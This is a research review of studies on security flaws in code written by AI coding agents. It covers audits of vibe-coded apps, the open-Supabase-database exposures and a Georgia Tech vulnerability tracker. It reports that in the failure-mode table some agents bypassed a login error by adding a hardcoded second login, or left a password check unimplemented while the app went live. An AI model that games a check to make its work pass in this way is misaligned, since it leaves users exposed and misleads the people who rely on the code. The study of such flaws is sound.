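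Training did little harm to the model's ability to write working code. The hint-guided stage lowered the share of working code on the two held-out tests by 1 to 2 points from its level after the first stage, but the share stayed above the original model's. All trained versions also beat the original model on SWE-bench Verified, a general programming benchmark, by up to 4.1 points. The choice of training examples had a larger effect. A version trained only on secure solutions wrote more working code on PatchEval-Gen, but its joint score fell from 13.3% to 9.3%, so copying finished secure code did not teach it to look for risks.

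*AuraForge* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) addressed a shortage of reliable security tests for training. Project maintainers' tests wrongly rejected 16.7% of secure solutions, often because they required one particular fix. AI-written tests that checked whether an attack worked wrongly rejected only 2.8%, and missed no more vulnerabilities than the maintainers' tests. Training on solutions that passed the new tests raised a very small model's joint score for working and secure code from 2.1% to 5.9% on SusVibes, and from 0% to 8.5% on a new set of JavaScript and TypeScript tasks. Nearly four fifths of the trained model's working code was still vulnerable, a share similar to GPT-5.6 Sol's. Microsoft was among the funders.

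Written guidance may also make an agent's code more secure without retraining the model. Guo and colleagues gave each agent a written library of security principles, revised it after the agent's failures, and kept only revisions that made new code safer without breaking much of it. On unfamiliar problems from the same benchmark, 97.1% to 98.5% of the agents' working code was secure, up from about 80%, and they wrote working code at least as often as before. The tasks were Python exercises that each tested for one type of flaw, which is much easier than adding a feature to a large project where nobody has listed the risks.

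## Agent-written code in public repositories

Researchers can use public repositories to study the changes people actually asked agents to make, rather than tasks chosen for an experiment. This should give a better estimate of how often agents introduce flaws in everyday work. In one large comparison, 2.9% of agents' pull requests contained a security smell, compared with 4.6% of people's. But researchers can study only the agent work they can identify, and much of it carries no label.

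### How researchers identify agent-written code

Developers save their work in commits, each of which records a set of changes along with an author's name, an email address and a short message. In *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, Khosravani and Mockus (2026) searched more than 180 million repositories for four kinds of trace that agents leave. They checked samples by hand, and the table shows the share of matches in their April 2026 data that were genuine.

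| Trace | Example | Genuine matches |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own account | Commits from Devin's account | 100% |
| Text in the commit message | A closing line, called a trailer, that credits Claude as co-author | 90.5% |
| A tag in the author's name | "(aider)" after a developer's name | 86.8% |
| A configuration file | A `CLAUDE.md` file with instructions for Claude Code | 92% |

A coding agent's configuration file shows only that somebody set the agent up. *Agents on the Patch Path* (2026), a study of security fixes, therefore treats such files as evidence that a project has adopted an agent, but not that the agent wrote any particular line. Of the 21,078 projects with a Claude configuration file, 63.6% also had commits marked as Claude's.

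False matches are a smaller problem than missed commits. Khosravani and Mockus found 850,157 commits by Claude Code in their October 2025 data by searching for both its account and its messages. Searching for the account alone would have found 28,154, or 3.3% of them. GitHub Copilot had configuration files in 92,276 projects but left traces in fewer than 0.5% of commits, and Cursor, an AI code editor, left none in commits.

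Results also depend on whether researchers search commits or pull requests. AIDev is a public dataset of pull requests that five agents opened between December 2024 and July 2025. It contains 814,522 from Codex, but Khosravani and Mockus found only 843 commits marked as Codex's. Many projects squash a pull request into a single commit when they merge it, which erases the agent's name. Claude Code shows the opposite pattern, with 5,137 pull requests in AIDev. A study of pull requests therefore covers mostly Codex's work, almost all of which a study of commits would miss.

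Some agent work leaves no trace because the developer commits it under their own name. In March 2026, commits marked as agent work made up 6.7% of the activity in projects that had at least one such commit. In JetBrains' survey a few months later, developers said that agents wrote 47% of their code. The figures cover different people and use different units, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that much agent-written code is unmarked. Researchers who compare agents with people will count that code as human-written.

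### Agents compared with people

*Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) compared 33,596 pull requests by five agents with 4,027 by people. The data came from AIDev and covered projects with more than 100 GitHub stars. Kraishan scanned the added lines of Python, JavaScript and TypeScript for text patterns associated with eight types of flaw, including SQL injection and unsafe file paths. Only 8,933 of the pull requests added code in those languages.

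The difference between 2.9% and 4.6% is unlikely to be due to chance. It came mainly from agents being less likely to write a password or key directly into the code (0.9% of pull requests against 2.2%) or to run text as if it were code (0.2% against 0.8%). No type of flaw was clearly more common in the agents' work.

Individual agents differed more from one another than agents as a group differed from people. Cursor had the lowest share of pull requests with a smell, at 1.6%, followed by Codex at 2.5%. Claude Code's share was 9.5%, about twice the human share. Kraishan also tracked merged pull requests for 90 days to see whether developers reverted (undid) them.

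| Author | Pull requests | Scanned for smells | Median changed lines | Reverted within 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 21,799 | 4,570 | 63 | 6.1% |
| Claude Code | 459 | 241 | 495 | 10.5% |
| Cursor | 1,541 | 571 | 96 | 11.4% |
| People | 4,027 | 1,225 | 52 | 11.5% |
| GitHub Copilot | 4,970 | 1,102 | 76 | 12.5% |
| Devin | 4,827 | 1,224 | 61 | 14.5% |

Only Codex and Devin differed from people by more than chance could easily explain.

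### Weaknesses of the comparison

The scan may favour agents, because it looks for the kind of mistake that models have learned to avoid. In Veracode's tests, models usually built database queries safely but did badly when they had to follow a user's input through a program. The scan matches text patterns, which can detect an unsafe query but not a missing access check. Patterns also raise false alarms. An early pattern for unsafe file paths matched harmless import lines, which inflated the count of that flaw about 150-fold until Kraishan corrected it.

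Claude Code's high rate may be mostly due to the size of its pull requests. Its median pull request was about eight times as large as Codex's, so it had more room for a smell. Kraishan also compared smells per line and still found Claude Code slightly above people, but this comparison doesn't remove the effect of size. It takes the chance that a random Claude Code pull request has more smells per line than a random human one and subtracts the chance that it has fewer. More than 90% of pull requests have no smells, so most pairs tie at zero, and the result depends almost entirely on how many pull requests have any. The reported value of 0.05 is practically the same as the gap between the shares of pull requests with smells, which are 9.5% for Claude Code and 4.6% for people. The sample is also small, with smells in only 23 of Claude Code's 241 pull requests.

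When Kraishan divided the pull requests into five size groups, the favourable result for agents over people appeared only in the largest. The data therefore don't show that agents write safer small changes, though smells are so rare in small changes that a real difference would be hard to detect.

People also choose which jobs to give each agent, and they may give agents the easier ones. *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (Siddiq, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) examined security-related pull requests in the same data. The median description was 42 words for Codex and 421 for Claude Code, which suggests Codex was doing much narrower work. Kraishan acknowledges being unable to separate the quality of an agent's code from the difficulty of its tasks.

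The revert rates are also hard to compare because Kraishan took the human pull requests only from 810 projects where agents were also active, but included agents' pull requests from other projects. The comparison covers 17,756 pull requests by Codex alone, whereas all five agents together opened only 9,750 in those 810 projects. Siddiq and colleagues also report that a single project supplied 8,913 of the 33,596 agent pull requests, so its maintainers' habits could strongly affect the averages.

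Kraishan detected reverts by searching for commits that touched the pull request's most-changed file and had a message suggesting a revert. As described, this method would also count commits that undid someone else's later edit to the same file. This may help explain why the human revert rate is 11.5%, when Khosravani and Mockus found that developers reverted only 0.9% to 1.6% of human commits. They also found that developers reverted Claude Code's commits less often than human ones in the same projects (1.1% against 1.6%), but reverted those of OpenHands, an open-source agent, more often (1.38% against 1.03%). People revert changes for many reasons besides security.

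Some of the pull requests counted as human may be unmarked agent work, which could make the agents' advantage look smaller than it is. If three in ten were agent work with the same 2.9% rate of smells as the marked agent pull requests, the rate for the truly human ones would be 5.3%. But if unmarked agent code is worse than marked code, it could have raised the human figure instead.

Kraishan's labels identify the product but not the model behind it, so the results can't show which models were responsible. All of the pull requests date from before August 2025, and newer versions may do better or worse.

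### How reviewers treat agents' pull requests

Hasan, Rabbi and Zibran (2026), in *The Quiet Contributions*, found that about 70% of agent pull requests to popular Python projects in the AIDev dataset had no comments. They ran Semgrep on the whole project before and after 4,762 of these uncommented pull requests, and the number of security findings stayed the same in 98.53% of cases.

That figure treats a pull request that adds one flaw and removes another as no change, which makes it less reassuring. For most of the agents, the share of pull requests that introduced the most common type of flaw equaled the share that fixed it. Among Cursor's merged changes, for example, both were 9.8%. Hasan and colleagues attribute this to coincidence, but Semgrep may have been finding the same flaw in a new place after the agent moved the code. The sample also comes almost entirely from Codex, which opened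 4,557 of the 4,762 pull requests.

Someone may have read the code in a pull request even if it closed quickly or without comments. In Siddiq and colleagues' data, half of Codex's pull requests that were unrelated to security closed within about a minute. Developers start Codex themselves, so they may have read the change before the pull request opened.

Siddiq and colleagues identified 1,293 security-related pull requests by agents, such as fixes for vulnerabilities and new login features. These took a median of 3.9 hours to close, compared with about 7 minutes for the agents' other pull requests, and received more than twice as many comments. Maintainers merged 61.5% of them, compared with 77.3% of the agents' other pull requests. In the same projects, maintainers merged 79.2% of security-related pull requests by humans, after a median of 7 hours.

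Siddiq and colleagues conclude that reviewers are more careful with agents' security work, but size accounts for much of the difference. Among pull requests with short or medium-length descriptions, maintainers merged security-related and other changes at nearly the same rate. Among those with long descriptions, they merged 53.4% of the security-related ones and 60.2% of the others, taking a median of 16.5 and 5.7 hours respectively. These differences suggest some extra care with large changes, but a long wait can also mean that nobody has started the review. In Kraishan's data, Claude Code's large pull requests waited a median of 12.6 hours for a first human review, compared with one to four hours for other agents'.

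Reviewers can miss flaws in a change even when they spend longer on it. In *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests*, Rabbi, Turzo and colleagues (2026) selected 675 security-related pull requests from AIDev, using stricter criteria than Siddiq and colleagues used. They compared Semgrep's findings before and after each pull request and found that 104 (15.4%) added at least one. Their breakdown by outcome works out to 51 of the 354 merged pull requests (14%) and 29 of the 219 that maintainers closed without merging (13%).

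If reviewers had often rejected code because of these flaws, the merged pull requests should have contained fewer of them. Reviewers may have missed the findings or judged them to be false alarms. Nobody tried to exploit the reported flaws, so the result doesn't measure how often reviewers catch real ones. The total of 853 findings is also misleading, because a few pull requests produced many of them. The most common type, a text-search pattern so slow that an attacker could use it to stall a program, accounted for 306 findings. Of those, 289 came from at most 15 Copilot pull requests, none of which maintainers merged.

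### What happens after the merge

Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026), in *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, followed agent-written code for longer. They collected 302,579 commits marked as the work of Copilot, Claude, Cursor, Gemini or Devin, from 6,299 projects with at least 100 stars. They ran static analysis on the code before and after each commit, then checked whether each new issue was still in the project's latest version.

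Nearly 90% of the 484,366 issues concerned maintenance, such as unused variables. Another 22,687 were security findings, from 5,142 commits, or 1.7% of the commits studied. More than a third of the security findings involved a single pattern in how a program builds file paths, which is dangerous only if an outsider can influence the path.

Overall, 22.7% of the issues remained in the latest version, but Liu and colleagues give no separate figure for security vulnerabilities. The other issues were not necessarily fixed, since an issue also disappears when a developer deletes or rewrites the file. Age made little difference: 21.3% of issues less than three months old remained, compared with 22.8% of those more than nine months old. Developers may therefore remove most of the issues they address within weeks and leave the rest. However, the older issues come from earlier tools and different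 projects, and about 15% of the survival labels were wrong in a sample that Liu and colleagues checked by hand.

The commits added about 1.5 times as many security findings as they removed. Liu and colleagues see this as a sign that AI tools struggle with security, but human commits might have a similar ratio, since new code can introduce flaws whoever writes it. The researchers left out a human comparison because they could not tell which unmarked commits were written by humans.

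Studies that compare agents' code with people's have looked at bugs in general. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues traced bugs to the changes that introduced them, in 2,275 merged pull requests by agents and 2,275 by people. The agents' changes were about as likely as people's to introduce a bug, or less likely, and most of the differences could have been due to chance. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) cites a result less favourable to agents, in which Rahman and Shihab found that developers modify agent code less often than human code, but that changes to agent code are more likely to be corrections.

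Khosravani and Mockus tested the question on a much larger scale. For bug fixes made by people, they checked whether an agent had made the previous commit to the same file. If agents introduced bugs at the same rate as everyone else, their share of these previous commits should roughly match their share of all commits in the project. It was lower, at 0.33 times the expected level for Claude Code, 0.38 for OpenHands and 0.56 for Aider, an open-source coding tool. In a project where Claude Code made 30% of the commits, it would have made the previous commit for about 10% of the bug fixes.

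Khosravani and Mockus call this their weakest evidence on quality. Between 15% and 46% of the later commits were missing from their data, so the commit that appeared to come just before a fix often wasn't the one that actually did. The method also leaves out bugs that agents fixed themselves, so it misses any mistake that developers sent an agent back to repair. This could matter a great deal, because 55.4% of Claude Code's commits had messages that mentioned fixing a bug, compared with 41.8% of human commits. The method also misses undiscovered vulnerabilities, because nobody has fixed them yet. Tracing published CVE records to AI commits at least restricts the question to security.

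### Leaked passwords and keys

Security companies can scan far more code than most academic teams, but they also sell products that address the problems they report. GitGuardian, which sells tools for finding leaked secrets such as passwords and access keys, counted 23.8 million of them in public GitHub commits from 2024, 25% more than the year before. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026) cites this figure and labels it as vendor-reported. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) cites a later survey that counted 28.65 million new leaks in 2025.

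Neither total shows that AI-written code leaks more secrets, because both include human code and neither is a rate. If commits grew by 50% while leaks grew by 25%, the average commit would contain about 17% fewer secrets than before. Agents could also leak fewer secrets per change, as they did in Kraishan's data, and still increase the total by making many more changes.

The survey of 2025 also found an 81% rise in leaked keys for AI services. This is weak evidence about coding agents, since anyone who builds a product on an AI model needs such a key and can leak it without using an agent. The survey also found 24,008 secrets in configuration files for the Model Context Protocol, a standard way to connect agents to outside tools. This figure is more relevant to the access that agents have. Of these secrets, 2,117 were valid, so a stranger who found one might have been able to use the same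 service as the agent. These leaks come from how somebody set up the agent, and they can happen even if all the code it writes is sound.

### Why the results disagree

Some of these results are compatible, though they appear to conflict. Kraishan compared agents with people, while Liu and colleagues compared the flaws agents added with those they removed. Suppose 1,000 agent commits add 30 security findings and remove 20, while 1,000 human commits add 45 and remove 30. The agents add 1.5 times as many findings as they remove, but still add fewer than people do.

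The gap between 2.9% and 15.4% has a different cause, since Kraishan started from the same 33,596 agent pull requests as Rabbi and colleagues. Rabbi and colleagues kept only the security-related ones, where an agent is more likely to be handling passwords, commands or untrusted input. They also used Semgrep, which has rules for many more types of flaw than Kraishan's eight and covers more languages.

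Benchmarks take this selection further, because every task is one where a vulnerability could be introduced. If 4% of everyday pull requests were like that, Claude Fable 5's 72% failure rate among working solutions would correspond to about 2.9% of all everyday pull requests. Kraishan counted smells, not confirmed vulnerabilities, so the 4% isn't an estimate of how common such opportunities are.

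The studies that favour agents are also not fully independent. Those by Kraishan, by Hasan and colleagues, and by Mazloomzadeh and colleagues all relied on AIDev, where Codex opened most of the pull requests. If people mainly gave Codex small, safe jobs in 2025, all three would have found reassuring results for that reason. The census and the study by Liu and colleagues include far more of Claude Code's work, but the census doesn't measure security directly and Liu and colleagues' study has no human baseline.

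Nearly all the security scans also cover only popular projects, whose maintainers may reject bad code or discourage people from submitting it. Liu and colleagues began with 587,118 repositories that showed possible signs of AI-written commits. Before scanning any code, they excluded about 98% of these by requiring at least 100 stars, which left 12,770. The candidates included no private company software, and many vibe-coded applications would have too few stars or never appear on GitHub.

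## Security audits of deployed applications built by agents

Deng and colleagues audited 200 live vibe-coded applications and found at least one vulnerability in 182 of them (91%). Security companies have also scanned many thousands of such applications from the outside and repeatedly found databases that strangers can read.

### How the audit chose its applications

The three researchers, one of whom works at Microsoft, began with 74,800 GitHub repositories that contained traces of Claude Code or Lovable, a platform where people build and publish web applications by describing them. Removing tutorials, tiny projects and very large ones left 38,078. The researchers counted a project as vibe-coded only if an agent had made the first commit and at least 90% of all commits, and had written at least 90% of the lines. This left 9,041 applications, including 8,695 web applications. Only 984 of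 the web applications had a working public address, and the researchers picked 200 of them at random.

The typical application in the full collection had about 8,000 lines of code, and eight days passed between its first and last commits. Deng and colleagues infer that few people reviewed the code before release. That is plausible, but they didn't measure review. An application whose owner read every line and had the agent make the corrections would also meet the 90% rule.

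Because the sample was random, it is a good guide to the 984 live applications. Allowing for sampling error alone, the true share with a vulnerability is likely between about 86% and 94%. The sample is a weaker guide to private software or to applications built with other tools, although the Claude Code and Lovable groups had similar results. The audit also grouped applications by tool rather than model, so the 91% figure probably includes work by both older and newer models.

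### From 11,150 reports to 1,186 vulnerabilities

Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, and GitHub Copilot, running GPT-5.3-Codex, each audited every application twice, once with security instructions from OpenAI and once with a popular public collection that also uses conventional scanners. The 800 audits produced 11,150 reports, many of them about the same flaws.

After merging duplicates and removing flaws that AI had not introduced, the team had 2,125 suspected flaws. A validation agent then checked whether an attacker's input could reach each one and tried a harmless attack on the live site, which left 1,287. Two of the researchers independently reviewed each of these and kept the 1,186 that both considered exploitable. Their agreement was high, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.87, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce.

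The agent discarded 39% of the candidate flaws before human reviewers rejected only 8% of those they saw. The reviewers never saw any real flaws that the agent wrongly discarded. They also worked from the AI auditors' reports, which may have made them more inclined to agree.

Missed flaws are harder to rule out. Outside researchers audited 20 of the applications blind and found no new flaws, but with a sample that small, up to 15% of all the applications could still contain new flaws that such an audit would find. The AI auditors also found 95.7% of the known flaws in Juice Shop, a deliberately vulnerable practice application. The models may have been trained on descriptions of many of those flaws, though some became public too late for that. Claude Code may miss the kinds of mistakes it tends to make, which would make the count too low. Using Copilot as a second auditor reduces this problem.

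### Types and severity of the flaws

The researchers rated 65.8% of the vulnerabilities critical or high (18.5% critical and 47.3% high) and 9.4% low. The table shows the five most common types, with the severe share of each calculated from the published counts.

| Type of flaw | Share of all vulnerabilities | Applications affected | Critical or high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broken access control | 28.6% | 64.0% | 79% |
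| Injection | 16.8% | 54.0% | 74% |
| Authentication failures | 14.8% | 51.5% | 71% |
| Cryptographic failures | 9.4% | 36.5% | 79% |
| Security misconfiguration | 9.1% | 36.5% | 56% |

More than three quarters of the access-control flaws were in code that runs on the server.

The share of findings rated severe depends on the audit's rules as well as on the code. An audit that counts only exploitable flaws excludes many minor findings, such as a missing security header. The security vendor Symbiotic Security included such findings when it scanned 1,072 applications built with Lovable, Replit and similar tools. Its report, *We Scanned 1,072 Vibe Coded Apps, 98% Had Security Flaws!* (2026), gives an average of 5.9 findings per site, almost the same as Deng and colleagues' 5.93 per application. But about half of Symbiotic's findings were low-severity or informational, and only 16% of the sites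 had a critical one.

Larger applications had more vulnerabilities in total but fewer per thousand lines. Agents may write large programs more carefully, or large programs may contain more code with little bearing on security. The lower rate could also result from the audit method. Each AI audit listed about 14 problems on average, and if auditors tend to stop at around that number, they will miss more in a large application.

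Deng and colleagues print OWASP's figures beside their own but warn against comparing them directly. Broken access control affected 64% of their applications and 3.74% of those in OWASP's data. Much of that gap could come from how thoroughly the applications were searched, since OWASP pooled test results from millions of applications, whereas four AI auditors and two people searched each of the study's 200 applications for anything exploitable. The researchers draw a more cautious conclusion from the rankings, in which injection and authentication failures are second and third in their sample but fifth and eighth in OWASP's.

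### Eight ways the flaws arose

Two of the researchers read the code, its commit history and any surrounding comments to find out how each vulnerability arose. They sorted the causes into eight "failure modes". The severe share for hallucination can be calculated from their totals for the other seven.

| Failure mode | Example | Share of vulnerabilities | Critical or high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden security rules | The agent puts outside text into a page without making it safe, so code in the text runs | 55.5% | 58% |
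| Demo-oriented design | The agent "encrypts" login tokens with an encoding that anyone can reverse | 14.7% | 79% |
| Incomplete change propagation | The agent adds a check to new code but not to old code | 9.3% | 66% |
| Function-fix side effects | The agent gets around a login error by adding a second login with a fixed password | 8.4% | 77% |
| User-dependent security | The agent exports database backups, and the user publishes them with the code | 6.1% | 67% |
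| Forgotten obligations | The agent postpones a password check and never adds it | 4.2% | 90% |
| Hallucination | The agent calls an encryption function that doesn't exist, and the program hides the error | 1.1% | 62% |
| Insecure instructions | The agent follows a project file that tells it to disguise a secret key by shifting its letters | 0.8% | 100% |

In the example of incomplete change propagation, an agent working on an application that processed video and audio wrote a function that rejects any request without a valid key. The agent attached the function to a new group of routes (the addresses at which the server accepts requests) but not to eleven older ones, including one that transcribes speech, so anyone could still use those without a key. Someone reviewing only the latest change would have seen a correct security check, because the problem was in code that the change didn't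 touch.

The forgotten password check was in a sign-in route that looked up users by email address. The database had no password field yet, and the agent left a comment saying that password verification should be added once the field existed and that the program would log the user in without it for now. The application went live in that state, so anyone who knew a user's email address could log in as that user. The owner could easily have missed this, since signing in with the right password worked.

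Most of the flaws break hidden security rules, which are requirements that the user's request doesn't mention, such as scrambling passwords before storing them. This fits the premise that agents make poor decisions about details the user leaves unspecified. However, repositories seldom preserve the user's conversation with the agent, and Deng and colleagues acknowledge that they could identify an insecure instruction only when a file or comment recorded it. Some flaws that they attributed to the agent overlooking a rule may therefore have come from the user's instructions. The replay experiment is stronger evidence, because asking for production-ready code reduced the share of runs in which these flaws recurred from 24.2% to 6.1%.

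### CVE-2025-48757 and the open databases

Many applications can also share a flaw because they start from the same default. Lovable applications often store their data in Supabase, a hosted database service. A typical Lovable application lets the visitor's browser query the database directly, using a key that every visitor can find in the page's code. In a traditional web application, the browser requests data from the application's own server, which controls what is sent back.

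Publishing this key is safe only if the database restricts what its holder can do. Supabase does this through row-level security, a set of rules about which rows of a table each user may read or change. Suppose the charity builds its volunteer site this way, with a page that requests and shows only the volunteer's own address. If the rules let everyone read the whole table, a stranger can still copy the key and request every volunteer's address.

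Matt Palmer and others discovered on 20 March 2025 that many Lovable applications exposed data. Attackers could read personal data and credentials, and in some projects also change or add records. In *CVE-2025-48757*, Palmer (2025) blames default rules that did not match what the applications were meant to allow. According to a post quoted in Intruder's *CVE-2025-48757* (2025), a scan of 1,645 Lovable applications found that 170, or about 10%, exposed data. Positive Technologies' *PT-2025-23236 · Lovable · Lovable* reports 303 insecure endpoints.

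The flaw has a critical severity score of 9.3. The US cybersecurity agency CISA notes that a demonstration attack exists and that attackers could automate it, according to the copy of the record published by GCVE (2025), a public vulnerability database. Automation is easy because nearly the same request works against every affected application.

Lovable disputes the vulnerability record. The National Vulnerability Database's *CVE-2025-48757 Detail* gives the company's position that each customer accepts responsibility for protecting their application's data. In *Statement on CVE-2025-48757*, Palmer (2025) agrees that the design shifts responsibility for security to whoever builds the application, but he considers this a cause of the problem. Customers who can't program are unlikely to know that the security rules exist, let alone whether they are correct.

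Flaws can recur with particular features as well as with shared defaults. *Extracting Recurring Vulnerabilities from Black-Box LLM-Generated Software* found that different generated programs tended to have the same flaw in the same feature, such as unsafe file paths in download functions.

A better default can prevent such flaws across many applications at once. Since 30 October 2026, new Supabase tables have been closed to direct requests unless the developer opens them, according to Abbi Labs' *Security monitoring for AI-built apps*, a page advertising a scanning service. Knight's *Supabase rebuilds its backend for agent-native governance* (2026) reports that AI agents create 60% of Supabase's new databases, so the change affects much of agents' work. But existing tables keep their old settings, and an agent can still open a new table with a bad rule, perhaps to clear an error message.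 *CVE-2025–48757*, by Pluto Security, another security vendor, reports that wrong or incomplete row-level rules were still the most common flaw in the company's scans of AI-built projects after Lovable and its competitors had improved their defaults.

### Scans across the internet

Three larger scans in 2026 looked for exposed data without examining the applications' source code.

In May, the Israeli security firm Red Access reported 380,000 publicly accessible sites, applications and other items made with tools from Lovable, Base44, Replit and Netlify. About 5,000 of them, or 1.3%, contained sensitive company data. Axios' *AI vibe-coding apps leak sensitive data* (2026) adds that some tools made applications public unless the user changed a setting. An internal tool could therefore be open to strangers even if its code worked as written. Red Access's chief executive said that in some cases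 he could have taken over an application and removed its other administrators. According to Index.vn's summary of a Wired report, three of the four companies objected that Red Access hadn't given them enough information or time to respond, but they did not deny that the applications were public.

UpGuard, another security company, tested about 300,000 websites that use Supabase. It used each site's public key to request a table called "users". Loupia (2026), in *Plus de 16 000 bases de données Supabase exposent des données personnelles*, reports that 16,326 databases (about 5% of the sites) were readable without a login, and Abbi Labs reports that 9,104 (about 3%) had personal data. The test may have missed databases that expose only tables with other names.

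The German security firm Crissy Field and the newspaper Handelsblatt collaborated on a study of Lovable alone, published in November. The study found 159,041 Lovable projects in a public web archive and examined the 34,545 that used Supabase. KIberblick's *Lovable-Apps* (2026) reports that 24,664 of these (71%) sent database records to visitors who had not logged in. Some apps need to do this, such as shops showing products and blogs showing posts, so the 71% is not a vulnerability rate. A better indicator is the 7,403 projects (21%) that sent records containing email addresses, although some of those may be public contact details. One forum exposed more than 80,000 profiles.

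| Scan | What it covered | What it counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lovable scan, 2025 | 1,645 Lovable applications | Applications exposing data | 10% |
| Red Access, May 2026 | 380,000 public items from four companies' tools | Items with sensitive company data | 1.3% |
| Symbiotic Security, June 2026 | 1,072 AI-built applications using Supabase | Applications with a critical finding | 16% |
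| UpGuard, September 2026 | About 300,000 websites using Supabase | Databases exposing personal data | 3% |
| Crissy Field, November 2026 | 34,545 Lovable projects using Supabase | Projects sending out email addresses | 21% |

These shares can't show whether Lovable applications have become safer since 2025, because each scan used a different test. They are all far below the audit's 91%, partly because a scan for open databases detects only one kind of mistake, while the auditors looked for any kind. Deng and colleagues cite a figure of more than 100,000 new Lovable applications a day in early 2026, so even a small percentage can mean many victims.

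### Comparison with human-written applications

None of these audits and scans includes a matched group of applications written by people. This matters because people made the same mistake before vibe coding existed. *18th March 2024* (Willison, 2024) describes a scan of applications built on Firebase, a Google service that also lets browsers query a database directly. The scan found about 124 million unprotected records in 900 applications, including 20 million passwords. Only 24% of the owners the researchers contacted fixed the problem. The post gives no rate to compare with the Supabase scans, but this design evidently led human developers into mistakes too.

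UpGuard blames applications built by coding agents for the exposed Supabase databases. Agents may well have created most of those databases, but that wouldn't show that they expose databases more often than people do. If agents create 60% of all databases and make this mistake at the same rate as people, they will still account for 60% of the exposed ones.

*SWE-chat* (2026), a study of real users' sessions with coding agents, compares vibe-coded and human-written code, but in individual commits rather than finished applications. The researchers ran Semgrep on each project before and after every commit and counted new findings in the files the commit changed. Vibe-coded commits added 0.47 findings per thousand lines, compared with 0.12 for commits written by people alone and 0.15 for commits on which a person and an agent worked together.

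This is nearly a fourfold difference, and it is the opposite of what Kraishan found, which was that agents' pull requests contained security smells less often than people's. Both results could hold if agents write secure code only under supervision, which would fit the shared commits being almost as clean as the human ones. The difference may also arise because people vibe-code different things, such as web pages with login forms and databases, where Semgrep has more to find. Nobody confirmed that attackers could exploit the findings.

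A fair test would run Deng and colleagues' whole procedure on human-written web applications of similar size, age and purpose. The result would depend on whether professionals or beginners had written them.

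## What vulnerability databases show

Public vulnerability databases cover released software regardless of who wrote it, but their records describe the flaw and the affected product, not who wrote the code. By 24 March 2026, researchers at Georgia Tech had traced 78 recorded flaws to AI-written code. The total number of new records has also surged, probably more because of AI-assisted searching for flaws than because of worse code.

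### How the Vibe Security Radar traces a flaw

The count of 78 comes from Georgia Tech SSLab's *Vibe Security Radar*, a project that the university's Systems Software & Security Lab started in May 2025. It works backwards from a published flaw to the code change that caused it:

1. **Find the fix.** The program collects advisories from several public databases and looks for the commit that repaired each flaw. If no database lists one, a language model searches the project's history.
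2. **Find the origin.** Git, the system that stores the history, can show which commit last changed each line. The program uses this to find the commit behind the flawed lines. If a project squashed several commits into one, the program gets the originals from GitHub.
3. **Look for an AI tool.** The program checks the originating commit for a co-author line, a bot's email address or another known marker.
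4. **Verify the link.** A language model discards cases in which the AI commit clearly had nothing to do with the flaw. An agent then investigates the repository, using up to 50 tool calls, and decides whether AI-written code helped cause the flaw.

One of the resulting cases concerns OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent that takes instructions through chat apps. On one of these apps, Feishu, its owner could list the people allowed to give it orders. But OpenClaw checked the list against senders' display names, which anyone can change, as well as their permanent IDs. A stranger could command the agent by copying an ID from the list into their display name. The radar attributes this flaw to Claude Code, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 verified the link.

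Each step can go wrong. The last commit to change a flawed line may only have moved or reformatted it. A missing access check has no line of its own, so the program has to infer its origin from the surrounding code. The lab puts the initial filter's precision at about 80%. The agent has to remove the remaining errors, but it is a language model and can also make mistakes. The agent only has to establish that AI "helped cause" a vulnerability. Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Sound the Alarm on Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code* describes the cases as the "direct result" of AI-generated code, which is a stronger claim.

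### The count so far

The radar found 6 new cases in January 2026, 15 in February and 35 in March. Georgia Tech's *Bad Vibes* (2026) reports that the radar found only about 18 in 2025. The March figure probably covers only part of the month, because the data on Georgia Tech SSLab's dashboard ended on the 24th. By then the lab had scanned 46,831 advisories and confirmed 78 cases, 43 of them of critical or high severity. The dashboard had still not been updated past 24 March in June, so the count leaves out most of the months in which records of all kinds surged.

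The count could have risen from 6 to 35 without AI code getting worse. Agents were writing more of the public code, and the radar's founder, Hanqing Zhao, told Infosecurity Magazine that Claude Code alone had made over 4% of the previous month's public commits on GitHub. The radar also counts flaws when someone discloses them, not when an agent writes them, so more searching would raise the count too. The total also depends heavily on one project, OpenClaw, which accounted for about 20 of the first 74 cases and five of the ten most recent on the dashboard.

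Of the 78 cases, 55% were rated high or critical, compared with about half of reviewed advisories on GitHub in a similar period. With so few cases, the difference could easily be chance.

### Why the count is a lower bound

The radar could trace a fix for only 24% of the scanned advisories, or about 11,200, and the 78 cases are 0.7% of these. That share is lower than Claude Code's 4% of commits, but this isn't evidence that AI code is unusually safe, because many of the flaws reported this year are in code written long before coding agents existed.

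The 0.7% also leaves out AI code that has no marker. In The Register's *Using AI to code does not mean your code is more secure*, Zhao warns against reading the count as a ratio, because the remaining advisories are only those where his team could not detect AI involvement. Some developers delete the markers their tools add, and Claude Code has the most confirmed cases partly because it marks its code so consistently. The count also omits flaws that never receive a public identifier, which excludes most of the small vibe-coded applications that auditors have examined.

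The lab calls its count a "strict lower bound", which is true only if every confirmed case is correct. The dashboard includes a warning about possible errors. If one case in five were wrong, about 62 confirmed cases would remain.

### The estimate of 400 to 700 cases

Zhao estimates that the true number of cases is five to ten times the number detected, or roughly 400 to 700 in open-source software. His example is OpenClaw, which had more than 300 advisories by March. The project relies heavily on vibe coding, but its developers had removed most of the AI markers, and the team could confirm only about 20 cases.

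If AI-written code had caused all 300, the radar would have found one in 15. If it had caused between a third and two thirds of them, the multiplier would be five to ten. Both assumptions are plausible for such a project. OpenClaw is a good example of missing markers because it combines heavy AI use with unusually thorough removal of the traces, but that also makes the result hard to apply to other projects.

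Correcting the figure for OpenClaw alone shows roughly how much the estimate depends on this step. The other projects supplied about 54 of the 74 cases. Adding all 300 OpenClaw advisories to these would bring the total to about 354, or 4.8 times the original count. Even this extreme assumption falls just short of the lower end of Zhao's range. The rest would have to come from hidden AI code in other projects, which the OpenClaw figures don't measure.

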